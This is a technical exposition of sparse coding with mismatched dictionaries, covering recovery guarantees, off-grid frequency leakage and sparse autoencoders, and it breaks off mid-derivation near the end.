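# Sparse coding with a perturbed or mismatched dictionary

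## Sparse codes and the dictionaries they depend on

Sparse coding describes a signal as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a much larger collection. Each vector is an atom, the collection is a dictionary, and the list of weights is the signal's code. Short codes exist when the dictionary suits the signal. For example, audio has a short code in a dictionary of localised sinusoids, and images have one in cosines or wavelets, which JPEG compression exploits (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026, *Mathematics of Data Science*). Engineers use sparse coding to reconstruct magnetic resonance images from fewer measurements. More recently, researchers have used it to split a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret.

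Most of the theory assumes that the decoder has the dictionary that produced the signal, but often it has only an approximation. Herman and Strohmer (2009), in *General Deviants*, list some ordinary reasons: hardware reproduces a matrix with limited precision, a model of a transmission channel rests on wrong assumptions, or a sampling grid is too coarse for the underlying continuous quantity. In other settings, the dictionary is estimated from data. The mismatch can make the code wrong even when the measurements are perfect. The size of the error depends on the size of the mismatch and, at least as much, on what information the decoder has about it.

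### The model, with three atoms

The signal y is a vector of m measurements, and the model is

y = Dx + e

D is the true dictionary, an m × n matrix whose columns are the atoms. The vector x is the code, and e is additive noise unrelated to the signal, such as thermal noise in a receiver. The support of x is the set of atoms with nonzero coefficients, and x is K-sparse if its support has at most K members. In many applications, people want the support itself, since it identifies which frequencies, source directions or features are present.

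A dictionary for two measurements might have three atoms of unit length, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Without noise, the code x = (0, 0, 5) produces y = (3, 4). So do (3, 4, 0) and infinitely many other codes, as always happens when a dictionary has more atoms than measurements. Sparsity favors the first code because it uses one atom, while the second uses two.

Two numbers measure how well sparsity can do that job. The first is coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute inner product between two different unit-length atoms. When two atoms are nearly parallel, a little noise can cause one to be chosen in place of the other. Here d₂ and d₃ give μ = 0.8. Bandeira and colleagues prove that n unit vectors in m dimensions have coherence at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is 0.5 for three atoms in the plane. For a fixed m, this lower bound rises as atoms are added.

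The restricted isometry constant δ_K is the smallest δ for which

(1 − δ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖₂²

holds for every K-sparse vector z. It matters because the difference between two K-sparse codes is 2K-sparse. If δ_2K is well below 1, two different K-sparse codes cannot produce nearly the same signal. Anyone can compute coherence by checking pairs of atoms, whereas deciding whether a matrix has a given restricted isometry constant is NP-hard in general. The bound δ_K ≤ (K − 1)μ connects the two, though it is often very loose.

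### Inferring a code from a known dictionary

Searching directly for the code with the fewest nonzero entries is also NP-hard, so practical methods do something easier.

Basis pursuit minimises the sum of absolute coefficients, ‖z‖₁, among all codes z that fit the data to within a tolerance ε, so that ‖y − Dz‖₂ ≤ ε. When ε is zero and the numbers are real, this is a linear program. Minimising this sum favours sparse codes because the set of codes with a given sum has its corners on the coordinate axes, and the solution tends to be at a corner. In the example, basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 5), which has a sum of 5, rather than (3, 4, 0), which has a sum of 7.

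Instead of setting a hard tolerance, the lasso minimises ½‖y − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁, where a larger λ gives a sparser code but a worse fit. In the example, it returns (0, 0, 4.5) with λ = 0.5. The atom is right, but its coefficient is too small by exactly λ. The lasso produces this shrinkage even with a perfect dictionary.

Orthogonal matching pursuit is the standard greedy method. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, sets out the loop:

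1. Compute the inner product of every atom with the residual, the part of y still unexplained, and add the atom with the largest absolute value to the support.
2. Refit all the coefficients on the current support by least squares, and update the residual.
3. Stop after K atoms, or when the residual is small enough.

For y = (3, 4) the inner products are 3, 4 and 5, so the method picks d₃, fits a coefficient of 5 and leaves a residual of zero. Lu points out the known weakness that the method never removes an atom, so a wrong choice stays in the support.

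How much does additive noise hurt when the dictionary is right? Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005), in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements*, gave what became the standard answer for basis pursuit. If the noise has length at most ε and the restricted isometry constants are small enough, then the inferred code x̂ satisfies

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C·ε

for every K-sparse x. Their constant C is about 8.8 when δ_4K is 1/5. They also argued that no method can do fundamentally better, because even an oracle that knew the support in advance, and only had to fit the coefficients by least squares, would make an error of order ε. Cai and Zhang (2013), in *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals*, later showed that δ_2K < 1/√2, about 0.707, is enough. Their formula gives a constant of about 4.3 at δ_2K = 0.2. The threshold is sharp in the sense that any weaker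 condition of the same form admits matrices for which basis pursuit fails at large K.

The condition in such a guarantee is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The three-atom dictionary has δ₂ = 0.8, which is above the threshold, but basis pursuit with that dictionary still recovers every one-atom code exactly.

### What a wrong dictionary adds

Now suppose that the decoder holds a working dictionary D̂ instead of D, and write E = D̂ − D for the dictionary error. Substituting D = D̂ − E into the model gives

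y = (D̂ − E)x + e = D̂x − Ex + e

The data follow the usual model with the decoder's dictionary D̂ and one extra disturbance, −Ex. Herman and Strohmer call this disturbance multiplicative noise and note that it is harder to analyse than additive noise because it is correlated with the signal.

In the example, suppose the third atom of the working dictionary D̂ is slightly wrong, (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The third column of E is then (0.2, −0.2) and the other two are zero. With x = (0, 0, 5), D̂x = (4, 3) and Ex = (1, −1), so the true signal is D̂x − Ex = (3, 4). The error cannot be detected from D̂ alone. Its coherence and δ₂ are both 0.8, the same as for D.

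A stronger signal makes additive noise relatively smaller, but not the dictionary error term Ex. The signal has length 5, so additive noise of length 0.5 is 10% of it. If the transmitter sends a signal ten times stronger, x = (0, 0, 50), the same noise is only 1%, and the relative code error allowed by the guarantee above is ten times smaller. The length of Ex, however, grows with the signal, from about 1.4 to about 14, and remains 28% of it. Averaging repeated measurements reduces independent noise but not Ex, which is identical each time if the code and the dictionary error have not changed.

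One could treat Ex and e together as noise and apply the standard guarantee to D̂. Herman and Strohmer do this rigorously for basis pursuit. But the decoder needs a tolerance ε large enough to cover Ex, and the size of Ex depends on the unknown code x.

### Wrong coefficients and wrong atoms

A code can be wrong in two ways. Coefficient error is the distance between the inferred and true coefficients, usually ‖x̂ − x‖₂. Support error means that the method has selected an atom that is absent from the signal or missed one that is present. The example shows both, for the same noiseless data y = (3, 4) and the true code (0, 0, 5):

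| Dictionary | Method | Inferred code | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, D | Basis pursuit, exact fit | (0, 0, 5) | Correct |
| True, D | Lasso, λ = 0.5 | (0, 0, 4.5) | Correct |
| Working, D̂ | Orthogonal matching pursuit, one atom | (0, 0, 4.8) | Correct |
| Working, D̂ | Basis pursuit, exact fit | (0, 1.75, 3.75) | One false atom |

With the wrong dictionary, stopping after one atom gives the correct support but a coefficient that is 4% too small. An exact fit also requires d₂, to account for the part of the signal that the misplaced atom cannot fit. This false atom remains when the signal is ten times stronger, and the last row becomes (0, 17.5, 37.5).

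A bound on coefficient error therefore does not guarantee that the recovered support is correct. If the bound is larger than the smallest true coefficient, a method can satisfy it and still miss the corresponding atom. Amiraz, Krauthgamer and Nadler (2019), in *Tight Recovery Guarantees for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit Under Gaussian Noise*, show that exact support recovery under additive noise depends on the ratio of the smallest nonzero coefficient to the noise level. Their condition is tight because, when it is slightly violated, orthogonal matching pursuit fails with high probability for some dictionaries and codes. A stronger signal improves this ratio when the disturbance is e, but not when it is Ex, because Ex grows in proportion to x.

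### Four kinds of dictionary error

The identity above holds for any E. What a decoder can do about it depends on what else is known.

Sometimes the only information about the error E is a bound on its size, for instance that its norm is at most 5% of the norm of D. Herman and Strohmer assume this through most of their analysis. E could be any matrix within that bound, including the one that does the most harm, so the results are worst-case guarantees and the decoder has no specific error to correct.

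In other problems the error belongs to a known family with a few free parameters. If a true frequency is f + β, where f is a listed frequency and β is a small offset, the corresponding column of E is roughly −β times the derivative of the atom with respect to f. If each sensor multiplies its reading by an unknown gain, then D = GD̂ for a diagonal matrix G, and E = (I − G)D̂. These errors have only one unknown per atom or per sensor, rather than one per matrix entry as in an arbitrary E, so a method may be able to estimate the parameters along with the code.

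In a third situation, common in statistics, the entries of E are random with mean zero and a known variance σ². A method cannot recover the individual errors, but it can calculate their average effects and subtract them. For example, if the entries are independent, the expected squared length of Ex is mσ²‖x‖₂².

The remaining kind of error arises when an algorithm learns the dictionary from data. It has no simple distribution and no bound known in advance. A learned dictionary may list the right atoms in a different order or with flipped signs, so E is meaningful only after the learned columns are matched to the true ones. More data can shrink the error. In a synthetic test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), with 100 atoms, ten active at a time, and 47 measurements, the correlation between inferred and true codes rose from about 0.5 to about 0.98 once the dictionary learner had a thousand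 training samples.

### Sparse autoencoders

The learned dictionaries that attract the most attention come from sparse autoencoders, or SAEs. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the vectors of numbers it computes internally. The SAE's encoder turns an activation into a sparse code in one pass, typically by multiplying it by a matrix and keeping the k largest entries. Its decoder multiplies the code by a matrix D̂ to rebuild the activation, and training adjusts both parts to make the rebuilding error small. The columns of D̂ are the atoms, and researchers interpret each one as a feature direction, meaning a direction in activation space that stands for some concept. These directions are only estimates, because training rewards good reconstruction and quite different columns can reconstruct about equally well. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*,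 Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained the same standard SAE from different random seeds on activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. When they paired up the columns from two runs, the average cosine between partners was 0.81, which corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, so two partners that far apart cannot both be the true direction.

The usual guarantees are hard to apply at this scale. The dictionaries in that experiment have 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, so their coherence is at least 0.033, and each code has 40 active atoms. Even at that minimum coherence, the coherence bound on δ₈₀ is about 2.6, while the theory requires a value below 0.707. Nelson and colleagues instead measure a relaxed form of restricted isometry, checked only on combinations of atoms that occur in the data. They also score support and coefficients separately, because one score can improve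 when the other does not. Between runs of the standard SAE, the supports overlapped by 40% and the codes differed by 49% of their average length. For a variant with a more elaborate encoder and a penalty on poorly conditioned atoms, the overlap was slightly lower, at 38%, but the codes differed by only 30%.

An SAE's code can also be wrong for a reason unrelated to E. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the encoder as amortised inference, in which one fast function replaces the separate optimisation that basis pursuit or the lasso would run for each input. This can make the codes worse. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) separates the two sources of error in synthetic data by freezing each trained decoder and recomputing every code with 50 steps of an iterative solver. The new codes were substantially closer to the truth where the learned dictionary was accurate.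 The gain from better inference was much smaller for larger dictionaries and for data in which some atoms were rare, where the learned atoms were worse.

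## A tone that falls between two grid frequencies

Basis mismatch is the error that occurs when a continuous parameter, such as frequency, lies between the values listed in the dictionary. Suppose a recorder takes 64 samples of a single noiseless tone in one second, and the dictionary contains the 64 complex sinusoids of the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), whose frequencies are whole numbers of hertz. The code for a 9 Hz tone then has one nonzero coefficient, while the code for a 9.5 Hz tone has 64.

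### Leakage

Let N be the number of samples, and measure frequency in bins, where one bin is the distance between neighbouring DFT frequencies. Atom k has the entries e^(2πikn/N)/√N for n = 0, …, N − 1, with k a whole number. These N atoms have unit length and are orthogonal to one another. The tone has the same form, but with a frequency f that need not be a whole number. Its coefficient on atom k is therefore just an inner product. With δ = f − k,

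z_k = (1/N) Σ e^(2πiδn/N)

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

z_k = (1/N) · (1 − e^(2πiδ)) / (1 − e^(2πiδ/N))

Factoring half of the phase out of the numerator and half out of the denominator turns both into sines, so that

|z_k| = |sin(πδ)| / (N·|sin(πδ/N)|)

DSPRelated's *Rectangular Window* shows that the same function, the Dirichlet kernel, is the spectrum of a rectangular window. The leakage comes from cutting a tone off abruptly at both ends of the recording.

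When f is a whole number, the formula gives 1 on the matching atom and 0 on all the others. For any other f, no coefficient is zero. The numerator is the same for every atom, because moving to the next atom changes δ by 1 and only flips the sign of the sine. The denominator is close to π|δ| as long as the atom is not too far away. The coefficients therefore fall off as one over the distance from the tone, which is slow:

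| Atom, by nearness to the tone | Tone a quarter-bin off | Tone a half-bin off |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Third | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Fourth | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Fifth | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Sixth | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The drop in amplitude from 1 to 0.64 (2/π) is the worst case of what engineers call scalloping loss, and *Reducing FFT Scalloping Loss Errors Without Multiplication* (2011) deals with correcting it. For sparse coding, the tail does more harm than the low peak. The two nearest atoms hold 81% of the half-bin tone's energy (squared length), but with N = 64 it takes 32 atoms, half of the dictionary, to reach 99%. The sum of absolute coefficients, which basis pursuit minimises, is 1 for a tone on the grid. For the half-bin tone it is about 3.6 with 64 samples and 5.4 with 1,024, and it keeps growing with the logarithm of N. *Spectral Compressive Sensing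 with Model Selection* (2013) describes DFT codes of this kind as "just barely compressible".

Recording for longer does not prevent leakage. Two seconds of data halve the bin spacing in hertz compared with one second, but a tone can still fall halfway between two bins, and the leakage depends on the offset measured in bins.

Spectrum analysers reduce leakage by tapering, which means multiplying the samples by a window that falls to zero at both ends. With the common Hann window, scaled so that a tone on the grid still gives 1 on its own atom, the half-bin tone gives 0.85 on the two nearest atoms, 0.17 on the next pair and 0.02 on the pair after that. However, a tone on the grid also gives 0.5 on each neighbouring atom, so no tone has a one-atom code.

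### How much sparsity a mismatch can destroy

The DFT dictionary has as many atoms as there are samples, so each signal has exactly one code. Sparsity matters in compressed sensing, where the decoder receives only M < N linear combinations, often random, of the N samples. Many codes then fit the data, and choosing a sparse one helps only if the signal has a sparse code in the decoder's dictionary.

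Chi, Pezeshki and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to basis mismatch in compressed sensing*, examined what happens to basis pursuit when a tone falls between two grid frequencies. The journal paper of the same title by Chi, Scharf and colleagues (2011) gives a fuller treatment. Both start from the observation that no physical scene is exactly sparse in a basis fixed in advance, since real sources do not fall exactly on grid points.

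Let x be the sparse code in the true dictionary D, and let z be the code of the same signal in the working dictionary D̂. Both dictionaries are square and invertible here. From Dx = D̂z and E = D̂ − D it follows that

z = x + Lx, with L = −D̂⁻¹E

Entry (i, j) of the leakage matrix L is the amount that a unit coefficient on true atom j wrongly adds to working atom i. *Measure What Should be Measured* (2012) instead treats the discrepancy as an additive error in the data, and says this choice does not change the main idea.

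The theorems concern the best K-term error σ_K(z), which is the sum of the absolute values of all but the K largest entries of z. It is zero when z is K-sparse. If no entry of L is larger than ε in absolute value, then

σ_K(z) ≤ σ_K(x) + (N − K)·ε·‖x‖₁

On each of the N − K atoms outside the K where x is largest, z differs from x by a sum of leaks, which is at most ε‖x‖₁. Summing over these N − K atoms gives the bound.

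Chi and colleagues also show that the bound is reached when every entry of L has size exactly ε and the phases make all the leaks onto an atom reinforce each other. With 64 atoms, four of them active, a mismatch of 0.01 per entry can then leave 0.6‖x‖₁ outside the best four atoms. With 1,024 atoms, the same mismatch can leave 10.2‖x‖₁.

Basis pursuit inherits the problem because its standard guarantee for codes that are not exactly sparse is stated in terms of σ_K. If the restricted isometry constants of the measured dictionary are small enough, the inferred code ẑ satisfies

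‖ẑ − z‖₁ ≤ C·σ_K(z)

for some constant C. Putting the two inequalities together gives an error bound that grows in proportion to both the number of atoms and the mismatch. The authors add that the same reasoning applies to any recovery method whose guarantee rests on the best K-term error.

For the worst mismatch, σ_K is as large as (N − K)ε‖x‖₁, so the guaranteed error bound for basis pursuit can be no smaller than C times that amount. This is only an upper bound, and the actual error may be far below it. The theorems therefore establish that the standard assurance is lost and that large errors are possible, but not that basis pursuit fails on a given signal.

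DFT leakage is also milder than the worst case. For one tone half a bin off the grid, the largest entry in the relevant column of L is 0.64 (after matching the phase of the true atom to that of its nearest neighbour on the grid). With 64 atoms and K = 1, the theorem allows a best one-term error of 63 × 0.64, or about 40, but the leakage formula gives 3.0. That is still a large error, since a tone on the grid has an error of zero. The error grows linearly with N only if the leaks are the same size on every atom. DFT leaks shrink with distance from the tone, so their sum grows only logarithmically.

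The guarantee bounds the distance from ẑ to the leaky code z, but not the distance from ẑ to x. Even an estimate that matches z exactly would therefore contain a spread of atoms around each tone.

The random demodulator is a receiver that multiplies an incoming signal by a random sequence of plus and minus ones, integrates the product, and samples the result below the usual rate. Its signal model assumes that every frequency present is a whole multiple of 1/T, where T is the length of the observation window. One research group called the device's sensitivity to this assumption a fundamental shortcoming compared with a rival design. In *Reconciling Compressive Sampling Systems for Spectrally-sparse Continuous-time Signals*, Lexa, Davies and Thompson (2011) argued instead that the sensitivity is common to compressed sensing in general, and that the rival has a different weakness arising from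 the same theory.

### Four modes, two of them moved

Chi and colleagues report numerical examples, at problem sizes common in radar and sonar, in which mismatch considerably degrades recovery. A small made-up signal with N = 64 noiseless samples shows how this happens. It is the sum of four modes (complex sinusoids) at bins 9, 10, 20 and 45. An analyst could look for the modes with three methods. Fourier inversion computes the DFT coefficients. Basis pursuit searches for a sparse code in the DFT dictionary. Classical linear prediction relies on the fact that in a sum of K sinusoids, each sample is a fixed linear combination of the previous K samples. It fits this recurrence to consecutive samples and gets the frequencies from the roots of a polynomial, so it needs no list of candidate frequencies.

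With all four modes on the grid, the signal has a four-atom code, and Fourier inversion of the 64 samples returns it exactly. Basis pursuit can also recover it from fewer measurements if the restricted isometry constants are small enough. If the first two modes move to 9.25 and 9.75 and the other two stay where they are, neither method can return the two new frequencies from any number of measurements, because they aren't in the dictionary. Linear prediction still can, and without noise it recovers all four modes exactly from as few as eight consecutive samples.

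The failure persists even at M = 64, when the decoder has as many measurements as there are samples. Sixty-four independent measurements determine the 64 samples, and the samples have exactly one code in the DFT dictionary, so basis pursuit with an exact fit must return that code. The leakage formula gives its coefficients. If the two moved modes have unit amplitude, bin 9 receives 0.90 from the mode at 9.25 and 0.30 from the one at 9.75, and bin 10 receives the same amounts the other way round. The total in each bin is between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the relative phase of the modes. Bins 8 and 11, which contain no mode, each receive between 0.05 and 0.31. An analyst looking at the largest coefficients would report two tones, at 9 and 10. The number of tones is right, but each frequency is off by a quarter of a bin, the amplitudes may be as much as 40% too low, and weaker false atoms appear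 across the rest of the dictionary.

The upper bound is also far above the actual error here. At M = 64, basis pursuit returns z exactly, so ‖ẑ − z‖₁ is zero even though σ_K(z) is large. All of the error comes from the difference between z and x.

It is less clear how far the comparison with linear prediction generalises, because linear prediction was designed for sums of sinusoids in consecutive samples and has no obvious counterpart for an arbitrary dictionary. But in this example, the samples contain all the information needed to locate the modes, and only the grid keeps basis pursuit from using it.

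### A finer grid

The obvious reply is to list more frequencies. A dictionary that is F times as fine has NF atoms at intervals of 1/F of a bin, so no tone is more than 1/(2F) of a bin from an atom. The leakage formula gives both the benefit and the cost. The benefit is in the part of a tone that its nearest atom cannot explain, in the worst case of a tone midway between two atoms. The cost is in the inner product of neighbouring atoms:

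| Refinement F | Atoms for N = 64 | Worst unexplained energy | Worst unexplained length | Inner product of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 60% | 77% | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 19% | 44% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 640 | 0.8% | 9% | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1,280 | 0.2% | 4.5% | 0.996 |

Fannjiang and Liao (2011), in *Coherence-Pattern Guided Compressive Sensing with Unresolved Grids*, found the same pattern numerically, with a relative gridding error roughly proportional to 1/F. In their example with 100 measurements at random times and a grid 20 times as fine as the ordinary one, each atom is strongly correlated with about 30 neighbours. The condition number of such a group of atoms, the factor by which errors in the data can be magnified in the coefficients, easily exceeds 10¹⁵. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so rounding errors alone can completely change the individual coefficients.

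Does the smaller error outweigh the greater coherence? By the standard coherence theory it never does. Fannjiang and Liao cite the usual condition for orthogonal matching pursuit to select the right K atoms:

μ(2K − 1) + 2‖e‖₂/x_min < 1

where x_min is the smallest true coefficient in size and e is whatever the right atoms leave unexplained. Apply this to the easiest possible signal, a single tone at the worst offset with no other noise, and count the nearest atom as the right one. The left-hand side is about 2.4 for the ordinary grid, 1.6 for F = 2, 1.17 for F = 10 and 1.02 for F = 100. It approaches 1 but stays above it. The error term shrinks like 1/F, while the gap between the coherence and 1 shrinks like 1/F², so the room for error disappears faster than the error does.

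Yet orthogonal matching pursuit works well on this signal. For any F, its first step selects the nearest atom, because that atom has the largest inner product with the signal. The condition is far from necessary, and coherence theory is a poor guide to how fine a grid can be. *Sparse Methods for Direction-of-Arrival Estimation* (2016) makes a similar point about convex methods such as basis pursuit. Work on methods without a grid showed that coherence between close neighbours does not matter if the true sources are far enough apart, although mutual coherence and restricted isometry suggest that a dense grid allows very few sources. These methods replace the sum of absolute coefficients with its continuous counterpart, the atomic norm.

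Tests of finer grids partly support this more favourable view. Moore and Davenport (2013) compared ℓ₁ minimisation with their own greedy method, which adjusts each frequency as it runs. The greedy method did better unless the ℓ₁ method used a highly overcomplete DFT dictionary, so a finer grid does improve accuracy, but it also takes more computation. Duarte and Baraniuk (2010), in *Recovery of frequency-sparse signals from compressive measurements*, likewise found that redundant dictionaries give off-grid tones compressible codes, but that the dictionaries' coherence severely harms standard recovery algorithms. They therefore barred the algorithm from using two coherent atoms at once, and Fannjiang and Liao build a similar exclusion rule into greedy methods for very fine grids.

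A finer grid does not ensure that each tone is represented by a single atom. In *Reducing Basis Mismatch in Harmonic Signal Recovery via Alternating Convex Search*, Nichols, Oh and Willett (2014) took 128 random measurements of 256-sample signals made up of tones at random positions between grid points, with noise 40 dB below the signal. They scored signal reconstruction separately from frequency recovery, and accepted a frequency only if it was within a fifth of a grid step of the true one. The oversampled dictionary reconstructed the signal well but typically put many frequencies near each true one, which they regard as overfitting. Their own algorithm, which estimates each atom's offset along with its coefficient, located the frequencies better.

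*Sparse Spikes Deconvolution on Thin Grids* (Duval and Peyré, 2015) shows that the lasso can return extra atoms even when every true component lies exactly on the refined grid and the noise is arbitrarily small. The paper studies spikes at unknown positions, seen through a smooth filter. If the filter passes only a band of low frequencies, this is the tone problem with time and frequency exchanged. On a sufficiently thin grid, and under a technical assumption on the spikes, the lasso returns two atoms for each spike, one at the correct position and one at an adjacent grid point, with the same sign. The extra atom stays on the same side of the spike as the grid becomes finer. The result holds when the lasso penalty λ is small in proportion to the grid spacing and the noise is small in proportion to λ. Continuous basis pursuit, a variant that lets each atom shift slightly, also produces pairs.

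Whether this matters depends on what the code is for. Someone denoising a recording can ignore a pair of adjacent atoms a twentieth of a bin apart. So can someone who later merges neighbouring atoms into one tone, provided that no two real tones are that close. Strict support error becomes almost meaningless on a very fine grid, and Fannjiang and Liao instead measure how far the recovered frequencies are from the true ones. A finer grid reduces this error for well-separated tones. But the pairs are a serious problem for anyone counting sources or trying to tell one strong tone from two weak ones side by side, and a finer grid moves the pairs closer together without removing them.

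A frequency grid can also be unable to fit a signal's covariance, regardless of sparsity or the number of measurements. *The Optimization Landscape of Carathéodory Decomposition of Toeplitz Covariances* (2025) considers methods that fit the covariance, meaning the average product of samples at each time lag, by assigning a nonnegative power to each of K equally spaced frequencies. For one source of power b in white noise of power σ², the ratio of the covariance at lag one to that at lag zero is a complex number with magnitude b/(b + σ²) and an angle set by the source's frequency. Any combination of grid frequencies gives a ratio inside the polygon whose corners are the K grid points on the unit circle. Midway between two adjacent corners, the edge of the polygon is cos(π/K) from the centre. If the source's frequency is at that midpoint and b/(b + σ²) > cos(π/K), the ratio lies outside the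 polygon, and no choice of powers fits the covariance, even if it is known perfectly.

With K = 64, this happens once the source is about 830 times as strong as the noise (29 dB), and with K = 640, once it is about 83,000 times as strong (49 dB). The analyst can make the misfit as small as desired for any particular source by refining the grid, but every uniform grid fails for some strong sources, which ought to be the easiest cases.

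Engineers still work around the same trade-off in tomographic radar imaging, which separates reflecting objects by height using several passes over the same ground. Here the dictionary lists possible heights. According to *Geometry-Decoupled Deep Unfolding for Gridless Super-Resolution TomoSAR Under Nonuniform Baselines* (2026), objects between the listed heights cause energy leakage, biased positions and spurious responses, and a finer grid "alleviates, but does not fundamentally eliminate" the mismatch.

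## A random sensing matrix known only approximately

In compressed sensing the dictionary is often a random matrix, because random matrices tend to have small restricted isometry constants. When someone builds such a matrix in hardware, or estimates it by calibration, the decoder's copy may be slightly wrong in every entry. In a paper written in 2009 and published in a journal the following year, Herman and Strohmer asked how much this error can harm basis pursuit if the decoder knows only its size. As far as they could tell, almost nobody had studied errors in the matrix itself, as opposed to noise in the data.

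### The size of the dictionary error

A K-sparse code uses only K atoms, so only K columns of E can affect its signal. Herman and Strohmer therefore measure both matrices K columns at a time. Let ‖D‖₍K₎ be the largest spectral norm of any submatrix made of K columns of D, which is the most that D can stretch a K-sparse vector. The relative perturbation is

ε_K = ‖E‖₍K₎ / ‖D‖₍K₎

or any upper bound on this ratio.

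In the three-atom example, only the third column of E was nonzero, with length 0.28, so ‖E‖₍K₎ is 0.28 for every K. But ‖D‖₍K₎ is 1 for one column, 1.34 for two and 1.41 for all three, which gives relative perturbations of 28%, 21% and 20%. An error confined to one atom is therefore a larger relative perturbation when the codes are sparser. If D and E are both Gaussian random matrices, both norms shrink at a similar rate as K falls, so the ratio hardly depends on K.

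Nobody can compute ε_K exactly for a matrix of realistic size, because with 512 atoms and K = 10 there are about 3 × 10²⁰ submatrices to check. The norm of the whole matrix E is an upper bound on ‖E‖₍K₎, though sometimes a loose one.

### The isometry constant of the working dictionary

Suppose that the true dictionary has restricted isometry constant δ_K. For any K-sparse vector z, the triangle inequality gives

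‖D̂z‖₂ ≤ ‖Dz‖₂ + ‖Ez‖₂

The first term on the right is at most √(1 + δ_K)·‖z‖₂. The second is at most ‖E‖₍K₎·‖z‖₂, and since ‖D‖₍K₎ cannot exceed √(1 + δ_K), that is at most ε_K·√(1 + δ_K)·‖z‖₂. Adding the two and squaring gives

‖D̂z‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ_K)(1 + ε_K)²·‖z‖₂²

This limits how much D̂ can lengthen a sparse vector. The isometry constant also has to cover shortening, for which the reverse triangle inequality gives ‖D̂z‖₂ ≥ (√(1 − δ_K) − ε_K√(1 + δ_K))·‖z‖₂. The possible shortening is never more than the possible lengthening, so one number covers both:

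δ̂_K ≤ (1 + δ_K)(1 + ε_K)² − 1

(The paper prints a slightly stronger lower bound, which does not hold in general, but the final result does not need it.)

With δ = 0.100 and ε = 5%, the bound is 1.1 × 1.1025 − 1, or about 0.213. If δ were zero, the bound would still be about 0.10, roughly twice ε, because the isometry constant is defined in terms of squared lengths.

### The error bound for basis pursuit

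With the working dictionary, the true code misses the data by Ex − e, so basis pursuit needs a tolerance t that covers both terms. The isometry constant relates the unknown size of Ex to the length of the clean signal Dx. We have ‖Ex‖₂ ≤ ε_K√(1 + δ_K)·‖x‖₂ and ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖Dx‖₂/√(1 − δ_K), and together these give

‖Ex‖₂ ≤ κ·ε_K·‖Dx‖₂, with κ = √(1 + δ_K)/√(1 − δ_K)

If the additive noise is at most a fraction ν of the clean signal, the tolerance t = (κε_K + ν)·‖Dx‖₂ is enough.

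The true code x and the inferred code x̂ now both fit the data to within t, so their difference h = x̂ − x satisfies ‖D̂h‖₂ ≤ 2t. The isometry property of D̂ would bound h immediately if h were sparse, which it generally isn't. But basis pursuit minimizes the sum of absolute coefficients, so this sum is no larger for x̂ than for x. The entries of h outside the support of x therefore have an absolute sum no larger than that of the entries inside it. Emmanuel Candès showed in 2008 that this is enough to bound h, provided that the isometry constant for 2K-sparse vectors is below √2 − 1, about 0.414. Lu still gives the noiseless version of that theorem under the same condition.

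Herman and Strohmer apply the argument to D̂. For an exactly K-sparse code they get

‖x̂ − x‖₂ ≤ C₁·(κε_K + ν)·‖Dx‖₂

C₁ = 4√(1 + δ̂) / (1 − (1 + √2)·δ̂)

where δ̂ = (1 + δ_2K)(1 + ε_2K)² − 1 is the bound just derived, taken at 2K.

The factor κ is the ratio of the most to the least that D can stretch a K-sparse code. It is 1 if every K atoms are orthonormal and 1.11 if δ_K is 0.1. The factor ‖Dx‖₂ makes the bound grow with the signal, as it must because the disturbance Ex grows with x. C₁ is the factor by which misfit in the data is amplified into error in the code. It is 4 when δ̂ is zero and goes to infinity as δ̂ approaches 0.414. Dictionary error therefore increases the bound in two ways, by adding to the misfit and by raising C₁.

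The full theorem also covers codes with many small coefficients beyond the K largest. It adds a term C₀·σ_K(x)/√K, where σ_K(x) is the best K-term error and

C₀ = 2(1 + (√2 − 1)·δ̂) / (1 − (1 + √2)·δ̂)

The tolerance must then be larger too, because E also acts on the small coefficients. For an exactly sparse code, C₀ plays no part.

Herman and Strohmer work two examples:

| δ_2K of the true dictionary | ε_2K | Bound on δ̂_2K | C₀ | C₁ |
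|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 2.75 | 5.53 |
| 0.100 | 5% | 0.213 | 4.47 | 9.06 |
| 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 4.19 | 8.47 |
| 0.200 | 1% | 0.224 | 4.76 | 9.64 |

In the second row, with no additive noise and ε_K also equal to 5%, the guaranteed error is 9.06 × 1.11 × 0.05, or about 50% of the length of the signal. With a correct dictionary and additive noise of 5%, it would be 28%. The guarantee is pessimistic partly because it uses the older theorem. Using D̂ in the sharper bound of Cai and Zhang reduces the amplification from 9.06 to about 4.5 and the guaranteed error to 25%.

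Herman and Strohmer describe the error as growing linearly with the perturbation, which is accurate for small ε, where C₁ barely changes. For larger perturbations, the error bound grows much faster than linearly. With δ_2K = 0.1, perturbations of 1%, 5% and 10% give bounds of about 7%, 50% and 254% of the signal's length.

The bound doesn't go to zero when the additive noise does. In *Robustly Stable Signal Recovery in Compressed Sensing with Structured Matrix Perturbation*, Yang, Zhang and Xie (2011) therefore distinguish "robust" recovery, whose error is at most proportional to the noise plus the perturbation, from "stable" recovery, whose error is at most proportional to the noise alone. Basis pursuit with a wrong matrix is robust but not stable, and they note that similar results exist for the greedy algorithm CoSaMP.

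### The ceiling at 19%

The theorem requires δ̂_2K < √2 − 1. In terms of the true dictionary, this becomes

δ_2K < √2/(1 + ε_2K)² − 1

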